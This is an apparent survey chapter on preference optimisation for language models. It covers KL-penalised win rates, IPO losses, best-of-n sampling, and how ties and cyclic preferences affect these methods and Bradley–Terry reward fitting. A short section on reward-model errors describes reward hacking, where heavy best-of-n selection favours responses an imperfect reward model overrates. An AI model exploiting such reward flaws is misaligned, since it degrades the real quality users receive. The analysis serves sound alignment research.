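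B is not obviously the wrong answer in that example, because it wins more often against the uniform opponent, which is what the objective measures. The result is a problem only if the developer wants a policy that also does well against other opponents, and maximising win rate against a fixed opponent gives no reason to expect that. The choice of opponent also matters in evaluation. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) finds that when AI judges compare models with a single baseline, the choice of baseline affects the reliability of the ranking about as much as the choice of judge.

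### A KL penalty makes the best policy unique

With a KL penalty of strength β, the objective is

the sum, over all responses y, of π(y) · s(y), minus β · (KL divergence of π from the reference)

The solution follows from rewriting this as a single divergence. Define a new policy π* by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the score:

π*(y) = (reference probability of y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z

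Here Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add to one. Taking logarithms gives s(y) = β · log(π*(y) / reference probability of y) + β · log Z. When this expression replaces s(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

objective = β · log Z − β · (KL divergence of π from π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the only optimal policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give essentially this proof. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) obtains the same formula by setting derivatives to zero and describes it as tilting the original policy by the reward.

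The rewritten objective also shows how much a policy loses by differing from π*. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) uses this result for games with a KL penalty, where the shortfall of any reply to a fixed opponent is β times its divergence from the best reply. In the tie example with β = 0.25, always answering A and always answering B have the same win rate against the reference, but their objectives after the penalty are 0.198 and 0.472. The best policy reaches 0.553.

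Cycles do not affect the proof, since it requires only a score for each response. The penalty also removes the existence problem with infinitely many responses. Win-rate scores are between 0 and 1, so Z is at most exp(1/β), and π* is always well defined. An unbounded score can make Z infinite, in which case no best policy exists. In the example about length, if the reference had the same distribution as the opponent and each response were scored by its length instead of its win rate, this would happen for any β below about 1.44.

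### The reference policy chooses among tied responses

For any two responses that the reference can give, the formula implies

π*(y) / π*(y′) = (ratio of their reference probabilities) · exp((s(y) − s(y′))/β)

If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1, so the two responses keep their reference proportions. In the tie example, the reference gives B three times as often as A, and the best policy does the same at every penalty strength.

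| β | A | B | C | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.217 | 0.651 | 0.132 | 0.534 |
| 0.25 | 0.242 | 0.725 | 0.033 | 0.584 |
| 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.749 | 0.002 | 0.599 |
| Approaching zero | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 |

As β approaches zero, the policy's probabilities approach 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B. When β is exactly zero, every mixture of A and B is again optimal, and the limit is the mixture with the smallest divergence from the reference, about 0.22.

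This is a sensible way to treat paraphrases. If A were a hundred wordings of one answer, together they would receive the probability that A receives now. It is harder to defend when two answers are equally popular with judges but differ in a way the comparisons do not capture. The reference's probabilities then determine how often users see each answer, and those probabilities come from earlier training with other objectives.

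Exact ties in score are also fragile, because developers estimate scores from data. Suppose A and B are equally good but the estimates are 0.61 for A and 0.60 for B. With β = 0.25, this error hardly matters, and B remains almost three times as likely as A. With β = 0.001, A becomes more than 7,000 times as likely as B. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to maximising an average, and argues that a KL penalty opposes the pressure to collapse without removing it and needs careful tuning. A developer who wants to keep both of two nearly equal answers therefore can't make β very small, even if doing so would slightly raise the win rate.

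The cycle example behaves differently because C alone has the highest score against the uniform reference. C's probability is 0.427 at β = 0.25 and 0.576 at β = 0.1, and it approaches 1 as β approaches zero. A and B are equally likely at every β because their scores are equal.

### The tie rule changes the penalised policy

All these numbers are calculated with half credit for ties. In the tie example, changing the credit keeps A and B in the ratio one to three but changes the gap between their score and C's. With β = 0.25, C has a probability of about 0.10 if ties earn no credit, 0.03 with half credit and 0.01 with full credit. A developer could compensate here by adjusting β, since the gap and β affect the policy only through their ratio. For example, no credit with β = 0.1 gives the same policy as half credit with β = 0.25.

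With more than two levels of quality, adjusting β is no longer enough. In this example, the earlier reference policy, with 10% poor, 80% middling and 10% excellent answers, is also the opponent. The table shows the best policy under each rule at β = 0.25.

| Credit for a tie | Poor | Middling | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Half | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Full | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

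Without a penalty, all three rules would select the excellent answer every time. With the penalty, the excellent answer's share ranges from 16% to 74%, depending on the rule. Most of the opponent's answers are middling, so a middling answer usually ties. It therefore scores almost as high as an excellent one when ties get full credit, and almost as low as a poor one when they get no credit.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) maximises the full-credit score. If rewards are continuous and ties never occur, this score is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference for every prompt. The best policy then has the same win rate on every prompt, about 0.77 at β = 0.25. The paper notes that rewards such as the share of software tests passed do produce ties, which makes its formula only an approximation. The error can be large. In the tie example, no policy can exceed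 a win rate of 0.6 when ties receive half credit.

### From the objective to a loss on labelled pairs

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues place these objectives in a family called Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO). Each one applies a function Ψ to every preference probability, averages over the opponent's responses and subtracts a KL penalty. This is nearly a penalised h-win rate, except that Ψ need only be non-decreasing, and a flat stretch in Ψ can create new ties. For example, if Ψ gave 1 for any majority, one half for an even split and 0 otherwise, all three responses in the cycle example would score one half against the uniform opponent.

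The main concern in the ΨPO paper was a Ψ with no upper limit. With the log-odds, a response that always wins has an infinite advantage over one that always loses, and no penalty is strong enough to offset it. If the reward gap in the tie example is 5 and β = 0.25, the log-odds version gives C a probability of about 5 in 10 billion, compared with about 0.034 for the version with ordinary win rate. The problem is worst with little data, because a response that won its only comparison appears to always win.

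They therefore recommend leaving the probabilities unchanged, and call the result identity preference optimisation (IPO). Because scores lie between 0 and 1, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/β), which is about 55 at β = 0.25. A response with a reference probability of 0.001 could then reach at most about 5%. This limit protects against overfitting but also makes it hard to promote an excellent answer that the reference almost never gives.

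A developer could maximise the IPO objective with reinforcement learning, using s(y) as the reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead derive a loss that uses labelled pairs directly. Call the change in the log-odds of y against y′, relative to the reference, the shift of y over y′. By the ratio formula above, the best policy satisfies

shift of y over y′ = (s(y) − s(y′)) / β

for every pair of responses. A developer could penalise squared departures from this equation, averaged over pairs, but the scores are unknown. The researchers show that a label of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss can stand in for the difference in scores without changing the solution. This works because both responses in a pair are independent draws from the opponent, so each response's labels average out to its score. After each comparison is entered in both orders, the loss becomes

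(shift of the winner over the loser − 1/(2β))², averaged over the dataset

IPO's opponent is therefore the policy that produced the data. If the pairs come from several models, or someone has selected them, the loss no longer corresponds exactly to a win rate against one known opponent.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target for the model's log-odds is the reference's log-odds plus a fixed margin of 1/(2β). If the reference favours the losing answer strongly enough, a model that meets the target exactly will still give that answer more often than the winning one.

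### What tie labels and cycles do to the IPO target

For a tie, half credit replaces the labels 1 and 0 with one half in each order. Equal and opposite shifts then minimise the two squared terms, so the overall target for the shift is zero instead of 1/(2β). A tie label therefore trains the model to keep the reference's odds between the two responses, which agrees with the formula for the best policy.

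In the tie example with β = 0.25, the target odds of A to B stay at 1 to 3 if the annotator declares a tie. If the annotator has to choose, the target odds become about 2.5 to 1 when they pick A and about 1 to 22 when they pick B. These forced choices average out over many comparisons, but a single one moves the odds a long way in a random direction.

Omitting ties can change the target itself. For a pair considered alone, the average target for the shift is always the pair's margin divided by 2β. If half the judges declare a tie between two answers and the other half prefer the first, the average target is 1/(4β) with the ties included and 1/(2β) without them.

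For a pair whose label is a probability p, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces the winner's likelihood with a weighted geometric average of the two responses' likelihoods, and does the same for the loser's with the weights reversed. Applied to IPO, this multiplies the shift by 2p − 1. At p = 0.5 the shift disappears from the loss, so the pair has no influence on training. In ordinary IPO, a tie label instead pulls the pair back towards the reference's odds. The two methods can therefore lead to different policies if training on other pairs has moved the model away from those odds.

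In a cycle, no policy can meet every target. At β = 0.25, the average targets in the cycle example are a shift of 0.8 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 1.2 for C over A. These add to 2.4, but the shifts around any loop must add to zero, because each response's log-probability is added once and subtracted once. The policy with the smallest IPO loss has shifts of 0, −0.4 and 0.4, so each falls short of its target by 0.8. The shortfalls are equal because the uniform opponent weights the three pairs equally. This is the same policy the formula gave, with probability 0.427 on C.

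This averaging cancels out the preferences in a perfectly balanced cycle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues simulated training on one comparison for each pair of three responses. They noted that the labels could form either an ordering or a cycle, and focused on the ordering. For the cycle, the policy that minimises the IPO loss is the reference policy, at any β. Three tie labels would lead to the same policy, so IPO does not distinguish three equally good responses from three that each beat one rival and lose to the other.

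### Responses missing from the data

The IPO objective has a unique best policy whenever β is positive, but the loss needs an additional condition to have a unique minimiser. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that it has one if the opponent and the reference can produce exactly the same responses and the trained policy is restricted to those responses. The loss is then a quadratic function of the policy's log-probabilities. It is flat only when they all change by the same amount, and normalising the probabilities cancels that change.

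The loss contains no information about responses the opponent never gives. Suppose the data in the tie example come from an opponent that gives only A and B. The loss requires the policy to give B three times as often as A, but it accepts any probability for C below 1, including 0.9. The objective still has a single optimum at β = 0.25. This optimum gives C a probability of 0.033 because judges would prefer A or B to C if asked.

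*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes a related criticism, that the IPO loss controls the ratios between compared responses but does not keep the policy close to the reference. The criticism matters little when the data cover every response, since the ratios then determine the whole policy. It matters more for language models, which can produce far more responses than any dataset contains. The formal condition may therefore hold for the policy that generated the data even though the dataset omits most responses. The probabilities of the missing responses then depend on where training starts and how the model generalises.

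### Whether training reaches the best policy

Training may not find the optimum even when it is unique. Zhang and Ranganath used reinforcement learning to train Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model, on several versions of the penalised objective. They relabelled two preference datasets with a judge model so that they could train on the same exact preferences they later used to measure win rates. On one dataset, with ordinary win rate and these exact preferences, the trained model beat the starting model 68% of the time at β = 0.1 but only 45% at β = 1. Unless the judge favoured responses in one position, the true optimum would score at least 50%, because a copy of the starting model scores 50% and has zero divergence.

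No choice of h was consistently best in these experiments. The amount by which training reduced the loss predicted the win rate better than h, β or the source of the preference estimates did. This is limited evidence from one small model, but it suggests that differences between the theoretical optima may be hard to see in practice.

The IPO loss avoids reinforcement learning, but Zhang and Ranganath argue that it does not necessarily track the win rate during training, because it weights responses by how often they appear in the data instead of how often the current model gives them. They make the same criticism of direct preference optimisation, a related loss that a later section covers. They conclude that developers should use measured win rates to decide which version of a model to keep. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on examples with three or four responses and left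 language models to future work.

### Training again against the latest model

Many developers repeat training, using the latest model to generate new comparisons. The opponent is then fixed within each round but changes between rounds. Chen and colleagues analyse this process for IPO with a balanced cycle, in which each of three responses beats the next with probability 0.5 + a. A uniform policy stays uniform from round to round. But if the latest model supplies all the data and the reference stays fixed and uniform, any small departure from the uniform policy grows into a lasting oscillation when β is below about 0.58a. For a = 0.2, that threshold is about 0.12, and the researchers can guarantee convergence from every starting point when β is above about 0.17.

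Replacing the reference with the latest model in each round removes this protection, and the oscillation then occurs at any β. Under strongly transitive preferences with a strict order, the same practice concentrates all the probability on the top response. Keeping the reference fixed makes training more stable, as does including some data from a fixed source.

Chen and colleagues also ran the process on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers on several qualities. They found oscillations in many of the 118 cyclic cases; another 4,924 cases were strongly transitive. These counts are weak evidence of how common cycles are, because they compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, which can create cycles that no annotator expressed.

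## Choosing the best of several samples

A developer can raise a model's win rate without further training by using best-of-n sampling. This method draws n independent responses from the reference policy, ranks them by a reward and returns the highest-ranked one, so generating each answer takes n times as much computation. The procedure still defines a policy, because each response has some probability of being returned. Ties and cycles affect this policy more directly than they affect the penalised optimum, because best-of-n has to pick a winner from the samples drawn, while the penalised optimum needs only a score for each response.

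### The formulas when rewards never tie

Suppose rewards are continuous, no two responses have the same reward, and judges always prefer the response with the higher reward. A response's quantile is the probability that a random reference response has an equal or lower reward. Without ties, this is also the response's win rate against the reference. The quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the scale of the rewards, since a tenth of responses must fall in the top tenth.

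The best of n draws has a quantile below t only if all n draws do, which has probability tⁿ. The density of the best quantile is therefore n·tⁿ⁻¹, and best-of-n multiplies the reference probability of a response at quantile t by the same factor. Two integrals follow:

win rate = ∫ t · n·tⁿ⁻¹ dt = n/(n + 1)

KL divergence = ∫ n·tⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·tⁿ⁻¹) dt = log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues give a short argument for the win rate of best-of-n. Best-of-n draws n responses and its opponent draws one. Each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

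Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that almost no other policy does better than best-of-n for the same KL divergence. The best policy is the KL-penalised optimum of the previous section, with the quantile as the score. It multiplies reference probabilities by an exponential of the quantile, while best-of-n multiplies them by a power of the quantile. The last column of the table comes from their formula for the optimum.

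| n | Win rate of best-of-n | KL divergence | Best win rate at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.193 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.804 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 1.204 | 0.890 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.835 | 0.941 |

The gap is largest at n = 2 and is always less than one percentage point. Best-of-n gets this close without using the divergence, which is hard to estimate for a language model. Gui and colleagues also caution that behaviour may change substantially even when the divergence is small. In their experiments, response length varied widely in ways that the estimated divergence did not reflect.

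### Where the proof uses each assumption

Under Gui and colleagues' definition, judges prefer one response to another if and only if its reward is higher. This makes preferences transitive. The proof uses this transitivity twice, to guarantee that any set of samples has a best one and to make a response's win rate against the reference equal to its quantile.

The definition also leaves out disagreement among judges. If judges preferred the higher-reward response only 80% of the time on every pair, best-of-2 would win 0.8 · 2/3 + 0.2 · 1/3 = 60% of its comparisons instead of 67%. The formula n/(n + 1) therefore gives the win rate according to the reward, and the win rate measured with noisy judges will be lower.

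The other assumptions are that each response has its own reward and that the reference spreads its probability continuously, so that no single response has a positive probability. Quantiles are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, which lets the proof use the density n·tⁿ⁻¹ and replace sums over responses with integrals. The assumptions are also why both formulas give the same numbers for every prompt. Gui and colleagues give full credit for a tie, but this rule has no effect here because ties have probability zero.

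The exponential form of the optimal policy needs none of this. Only the numbers in the table depend on distinct rewards.

Real responses are discrete. In an appendix, Gui and colleagues drop continuity but still assume that different responses have different rewards, so ties occur only when best-of-n and its opponent produce the same response. They prove that n/(n + 1) lies between the no-credit and full-credit win rates, and that it differs from either by at most n times the chance that two reference draws coincide. That chance is tiny for long answers, which rarely repeat word for word, but can be large for short factual ones. The appendix does not cover different responses with equal rewards, which are common when the reward is a rating from 1 to 5 or a count of passed tests.

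### How ties lower both numbers

Suppose the reference gives one good response and one bad response with equal probability, and n = 2. Best-of-2 returns the bad response only when both draws are bad, which happens a quarter of the time. With half credit, the good response scores 0.75 against the reference and the bad one 0.25, so

win rate = 0.75 · 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.25 = 0.625

KL divergence = 0.75 · log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 · log(0.25/0.5) = 0.131

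The continuous formulas give a win rate of 0.667 and a divergence of 0.193. Both are too high because in half of all draws the two samples are identical, so the second adds nothing. The error in the divergence grows with n. As n increases, the policy approaches one that always gives the good response, which has a win rate of 0.75 and a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula already gives a divergence of 3.6 at n = 100.

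Beirami and colleagues, who use this example, prove that both formulas are upper bounds when the set of possible responses is finite. Their proof assumes that no two responses have the same reward, and it gives half credit when the two policies produce the same response. The win-rate bound holds because a discrete response occupies a range of quantiles. If that range contained many slightly different responses, repeated sampling would favour the better ones, but a single response can only score the midpoint. The bound also depends on the tie rule, since with full credit for ties, best-of-2 in the example has a win rate of 0.875, above the bound of 2/3.

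They also bound the errors. Let q be the chance that two independent reference draws are the same response. The win rate is at most (n − 1)·q/2 below the value its formula gives, and the divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)·q below. For 1,000 equally likely responses and n = 8, these bounds are 0.0035 and 0.11. As n grows, if the best response has a reference probability of ε, the shortfall in win rate approaches ε/2 and the error in the divergence grows without limit.

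Researchers had often treated the divergence formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues point out that it overstates how far best-of-n moves from the reference, so published comparisons that relied on it made best-of-n look worse than it was. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula as an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimate of the divergence based on the reference probability of the response that best-of-n returns, since a likely response suggests many duplicates among the samples. They tested the estimate with Gemma 9B, a small open model. For prompts with little variety in the answers, such as one asking for the capital of France, the formula was already far off at n = 20, while their estimate was close. They conjecture that the estimate is never too low on average. Tens of thousands of random examples support the conjecture,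 but it has not been proved.

### The rule for breaking ties

When several samples share the highest reward, the procedure needs a rule to choose among them. In the tie example, best-of-2 returns C only when both draws are C, so C has probability 0.04 under any rule. The rule determines how the remaining 0.96 is split between A and B.

| Rule when A and B tie | A | B | C | Win rate | KL divergence |
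|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the tied samples at random | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.111 |
| Always pick A | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.147 |
| Always pick B | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.157 |

All three rules give the same win rate, but the random rule stays closest to the reference. It keeps A and B in their reference proportions and gives exactly the KL-penalised optimum for β of about 0.28. As n grows, the random rule approaches probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, while always picking A leads to a policy that gives only A and is much further from the reference. When ties are common, whether best-of-n is near-optimal therefore depends on the tie-breaking rule. A fixed rule is easy to adopt by accident, for example by sorting tied responses alphabetically.

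The random choice should also be among samples, not distinct responses. If the draws are A, B and B, picking a sample at random returns B two times in three. Removing duplicates first would reduce that to half the time, and for large n it would make A and B equally likely.

Random tie-breaking can also recover the continuous formulas, but only in a limited sense. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) give each sample a random value within the range of quantiles its reward level covers. With one good and one bad response, every good sample gets a value between 0.5 and 1 and every bad sample a value between 0 and 0.5. They prove that these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for reference draws, as quantiles are in the continuous case. If the procedure returns the sample with the highest value, that value exceeds the opponent's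 with probability n/(n + 1).

A judge sees the response but not its random value. The procedure selects partly for high random values, so the returned sample tends to have a high value within its level, which helps it win ties when the values decide them. A judge who gives half credit for ties ignores this advantage, so the win rate in the example drops from 0.667 back to 0.625. The win-rate formula is therefore exact only if the same random values also break ties with the opponent. Similarly, the divergence formula is exact for the response and its random value together, but too high for the response alone. For ordinary contests, both formulas are upper bounds, and they are good approximations when ties are rare.

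Rewind-and-repeat, a related procedure that Beirami and colleagues also analyse, draws responses until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. If a reference response reaches the threshold with probability w, the win rate is exactly 1 − w/2 and the KL divergence is exactly log(1/w), even with ties. In the tie example, a threshold that admits A and B gives w = 0.8, a win rate of 0.6 and a divergence of 0.22. When rewards are continuous, this procedure is less efficient than best-of-n. At a divergence of 0.193, its win rate is 0.588, compared with 0.667 for best-of-2.

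### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

To avoid the cost of drawing n samples for every answer, Gui and colleagues train a model to imitate the best-of-n policy. For each training prompt, they generate n responses and keep the ones with the highest and lowest rewards. Their method, BoNBoN, combines ordinary fine-tuning on the highest with an IPO loss on the pair. The loss needs a target for the shift between the two responses, and they set it to the average shift under the best-of-n policy itself:

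target shift = (n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

The target is 1 for n = 2 and about 18 for n = 8. The derivation assumes evenly spread quantiles, so the target is too large when rewards tie. In the tie example with n = 2 and random tie-breaking, the shift is log 6, or 1.79, when exactly one of the two samples is C, and zero otherwise. Exactly one sample is C in 32% of pairs, so the correct average is 0.57. A target of 1 would also push A and B apart, in a random direction, whenever one sample was A and the other was B.

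Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia-2.8b, using an existing reward model as the judge. The method reached high win rates while changing the model's behaviour less in other respects than the alternatives they tried, some of which nearly doubled response length to reach a similar win rate. The judge's rewards were decimal numbers, so ties were probably too rare for the experiments to reveal this problem.

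### Cycles leave no best sample

A developer may have only a judge that compares two responses at a time, with no reward to rank them. If the judge's preferences are cyclic, a set of samples may have no best member, as when three draws in the cycle example produce A, B and C.

A knockout tournament compares two samples, then compares the winner with the third. This always produces an overall winner, but if the majority preference decides each comparison, the order of comparisons determines which sample wins.

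| First match | Winner | Final | Response returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The response that skips the first match always wins, so whoever arranges the matches chooses the answer. A random order removes this influence but makes the three responses equally likely to win, which is no better than picking one without a judge.

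In this example, the procedure returns each response with probability one third for any n, the same as under the reference, even when some draws are duplicates. With n = 2, for instance, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The win rate therefore stays at 0.5 and the KL divergence at zero as n grows. The argument about n + 1 draws fails here because it assumes that one of them is the best.

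If a single random judge decides each match, the procedure preserves some information about the size of the majorities. For n = 2, the probability of returning a response is then twice its reference probability times its Borda score against the reference. C's probability rises to 0.378, but the win rate is still only 0.504.

Ranking the samples by their Borda scores works better, because scores always form an order, though possibly one with ties. C ranks first and A and B tie, so best-of-2 with random tie-breaking returns C with probability 5/9 and has a win rate of 0.522. No value of n can raise the win rate above 0.567, the win rate of always answering C. Ranking by Borda score also requires more comparisons, because the developer has to estimate each sample's score by comparing it with many reference responses.

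### When the reward model makes mistakes

The formulas above use the same reward to select the sample and to determine which response wins. In practice, a developer selects with a learned reward model but cares about the judgments of people or a stronger judge model. Sriraman and Block study how well best-of-n does when the two differ. They assume that a true reward exists, which rules out cycles, and they count a tie as half a win.

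The reward model's quality is measured by its pairwise error, the average gap between the predicted and true preference on two random reference responses. The error is 1 when the model reverses a preference, and one half when it predicts a tie where there is a preference or a preference where there is a tie. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of a response by at most n, so its true win rate can fall below the win rate computed with the reward model by at most n times the pairwise error.

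Suppose the reward model ranks the worst 1% of responses above all the others but makes no other mistakes. Its pairwise error is then about 0.02.

| n | Win rate according to the reward model | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

Drawing more samples helps at first, but it also makes an overrated response more likely to appear and be chosen. This is an example of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect measure makes the real result worse.

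Sriraman and Block's main result is that best-of-n is still close to optimal if the developer chooses n well. They bound how far its true win rate can fall below that of an arbitrary target policy. The first part of the bound is the pairwise error multiplied by n and a logarithmic factor, so it increases with n. The second part is the share of the target's probability that exceeds a certain multiple of the reference's, which decreases as n grows because the multiple grows with n. They also prove that no method that only draws reference responses and looks up their learned rewards can do better in the worst case, apart from the logarithmic factor and a constant.

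In that proof's worst case, all responses tie under the reward model, but the true reward is higher for a small group of them, so no selection rule can identify that group. The proof also assumes that each individual response has zero probability under the reference, so it does not strictly apply to discrete text.

The result contrasts with that of Huang and colleagues (2025), who found best-of-n suboptimal for average reward. The two findings are compatible because a rare response with a badly wrong reward can dominate an average but can lose only the few comparisons in which it appears. The new result therefore supports best-of-n only where win rate is the right measure. A developer who worries about rare but very harmful answers has reason to prefer the older analysis.

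Choosing n well requires some knowledge of the reward model's errors. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that is less sensitive to this choice. It draws N samples and returns a random one from the top 1/M, breaking ties at random, though the developer still has to choose M. In the example above, returning a random response from the top tenth gives a true win rate of about 0.86 for large N, and drawing more samples does not reduce it.

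For large N and continuous rewards, this variant is the same policy as rewind-and-repeat with w = 1/M. With a perfect reward model, it would be slightly less efficient than best-of-N. Sampling from the top tenth wins 95% of contests at a KL divergence of 2.30, while best-of-26 wins 96% at about the same divergence. The developer accepts the lower win rate to limit how often mistakes that the reward model scores highly can appear.

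Sriraman and Block extend both guarantees to any opponent that gives no response more than L times as often as the reference does. The part of the limit that comes from the reward model's errors then grows by a factor of L. The condition on the opponent can be very restrictive when the opponent is strong, because a strong opponent may often give answers that the reference almost never produces.

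## Fitting a single reward to tied or cyclic comparisons

Best-of-n sampling ranks its samples by a reward, which developers usually have to learn from comparisons. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also learns a reward from comparisons, then trains the policy to maximise it, usually with a KL penalty. Once every response has a fixed, finite reward, this training step has a solution even if the preferences are cyclic. Most of the trouble with ties and cycles therefore arises in fitting the reward.

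### The two steps

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry reward model as the canonical one. Developers choose the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable, which means minimising

loss = the sum, over all comparisons, of log(1 + exp(reward of the loser − reward of the winner))

A comparison contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss if the two rewards are equal. Its contribution falls towards zero as the winner's reward rises above the loser's, and grows roughly in proportion to the gap if the loser's reward is higher.

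In the second step, the reward r(y) replaces the win-rate score in the earlier derivation. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Adding the same constant to every reward changes neither the loss nor this policy, so only differences between rewards matter.

### When finite rewards exist

If A wins every comparison with B, widening the gap between their rewards always lowers the loss, so no finite rewards minimise it. The same problem arises if a group of responses wins every comparison with the rest, even when weaker responses sometimes beat stronger ones within the group. Raising all the group's rewards by the same amount lowers the loss on comparisons with responses outside the group and leaves the loss on other comparisons unchanged.

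In 1957 the mathematician L. R. Ford Jr. showed that a finite solution exists if and only if, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition using a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten. The condition holds when every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows. The solution is then unique once the additive constant in the rewards is fixed.

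Ford's condition is sufficient because it makes the loss grow without limit if the rewards spread apart without limit. In that case, at least one gap between neighbouring rewards must also grow without limit, and by the condition some response below that gap has beaten one above it. The loss on that comparison then grows without limit, so the minimum must lie at finite rewards. It is unique up to adding the same constant to every reward, because the loss is strictly convex in the reward difference of each compared pair and these differences determine all the others.

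Comparing all the responses with one another, directly or through intermediaries, is not enough to meet the condition. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that the condition depends on who won, so nobody can check it before collecting the labels. When it fails, some fitted preference probabilities go to 0 or 1. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, note that this can also happen in an extended model with a separate outcome for ties. The next section covers models of this type.

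Preference data for language models often fail the condition when each prompt is considered separately. If a prompt has one pair of responses and one label, one response has won every comparison. The fit may still be finite, because the same network scores the responses to all prompts, so disagreement on one prompt limits the rewards on others. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes this effect for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. Each disputed comparison increases the loss when the reward gap is large, whichever response the gap favors. If the disputed comparisons cover every direction in the feature space, the weights stay finite.

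Developers can also force a finite solution by penalizing large rewards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to the average loss, which gives a single finite solution for any data and also fixes the rewards' additive constant. The fitted gap between two rewards may then depend more on λ than on the judges' preferences. If A always beats B, the gap is about 2.1 for λ = 0.1 and 3.9 for λ = 0.01.

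### How half-wins can create a finite solution

If a tie between A and B counts as half a win for each, its loss is the average of the loss for a win by A and the loss for a win by B. This average is lowest when the two rewards are equal and grows without limit as they move apart. In the comparison graph, a tie adds an arrow in each direction between A and B, which can be enough to meet Ford's condition.

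Suppose A beats B nine times and they tie once. The treatment of the tie has a large effect on the fitted gap:

| Treatment of the tie | Wins for A and B | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Omit it | 9 and 0 | infinite |
| Half credit | 9.5 and 0.5 | 2.94 |
| Random label, in favour of A | 10 and 0 | infinite |
| Random label, in favour of B | 9 and 1 | 2.20 |

Suppose one response beats another in nine of ten comparisons and ties in the tenth. If the tie counts as half a win for each, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of ln(9.5/0.5), or about 2.94. With 99 wins and one tie, the gap would be about 5.29, so a few labels can determine the scale of the rewards.

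A tie can also connect responses that differ in quality. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A and C tie, with one comparison each. Without the tie, A has won its only comparison and there is no finite solution. If the tie counts as half a win for each response, the fitted rewards for A, B and C are about 0.76, 0 and −0.76. The model then predicts that A beats C 82% of the time, although their only direct comparison was a tie. Bradley–Terry cannot represent all three results, because a reward that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C.

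Counting each tie between A and B as half a win for both does not give the tie example a finite solution, because C never wins or ties. The loss keeps falling as the rewards of A and B rise together above C's. If judges compared each pair 100 times and one comparison of A with C were a tie, the gap between C's reward and the other two would be finite, at about 6.

### Why the fitted rewards follow Borda scores

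If preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted reward is a compromise among the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues analyse an idealised setting in which the preference probabilities are known, both responses in each pair are drawn independently from one comparison distribution, and each response can have any reward. They show that if a finite minimum exists, the fitted rewards rank the responses by their Borda scores.

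The proof is short. At the minimum, a small change in any one reward leaves the loss flat. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

where z is a response drawn from the comparison distribution. The right side is y's Borda score, and the left side is the score that the fitted model predicts for y. Now let f(t) be the predicted score of a response with reward t. Each term in its average rises with t, so f is strictly increasing. Every response's Borda score is f of its reward, with the same f throughout. A higher Borda score therefore means a higher reward, and equal scores mean equal rewards.

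Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result for uniformly drawn pairs and show that their squared penalty does not change the order. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, though he and several later authors assumed the preferences followed Bradley–Terry.

Maximising the fitted reward without a penalty therefore selects the same responses as maximising win rate against the comparison distribution. With a penalty, the two policies differ because f is curved. When all the rewards are close together, the gap between two responses' Borda scores is about a quarter of the gap between their rewards, so maximising the fitted reward with a penalty of β is much like maximising win rate with a penalty of β/4. When the gaps are large, maximising the fitted reward separates responses much more sharply than maximising win rate does.

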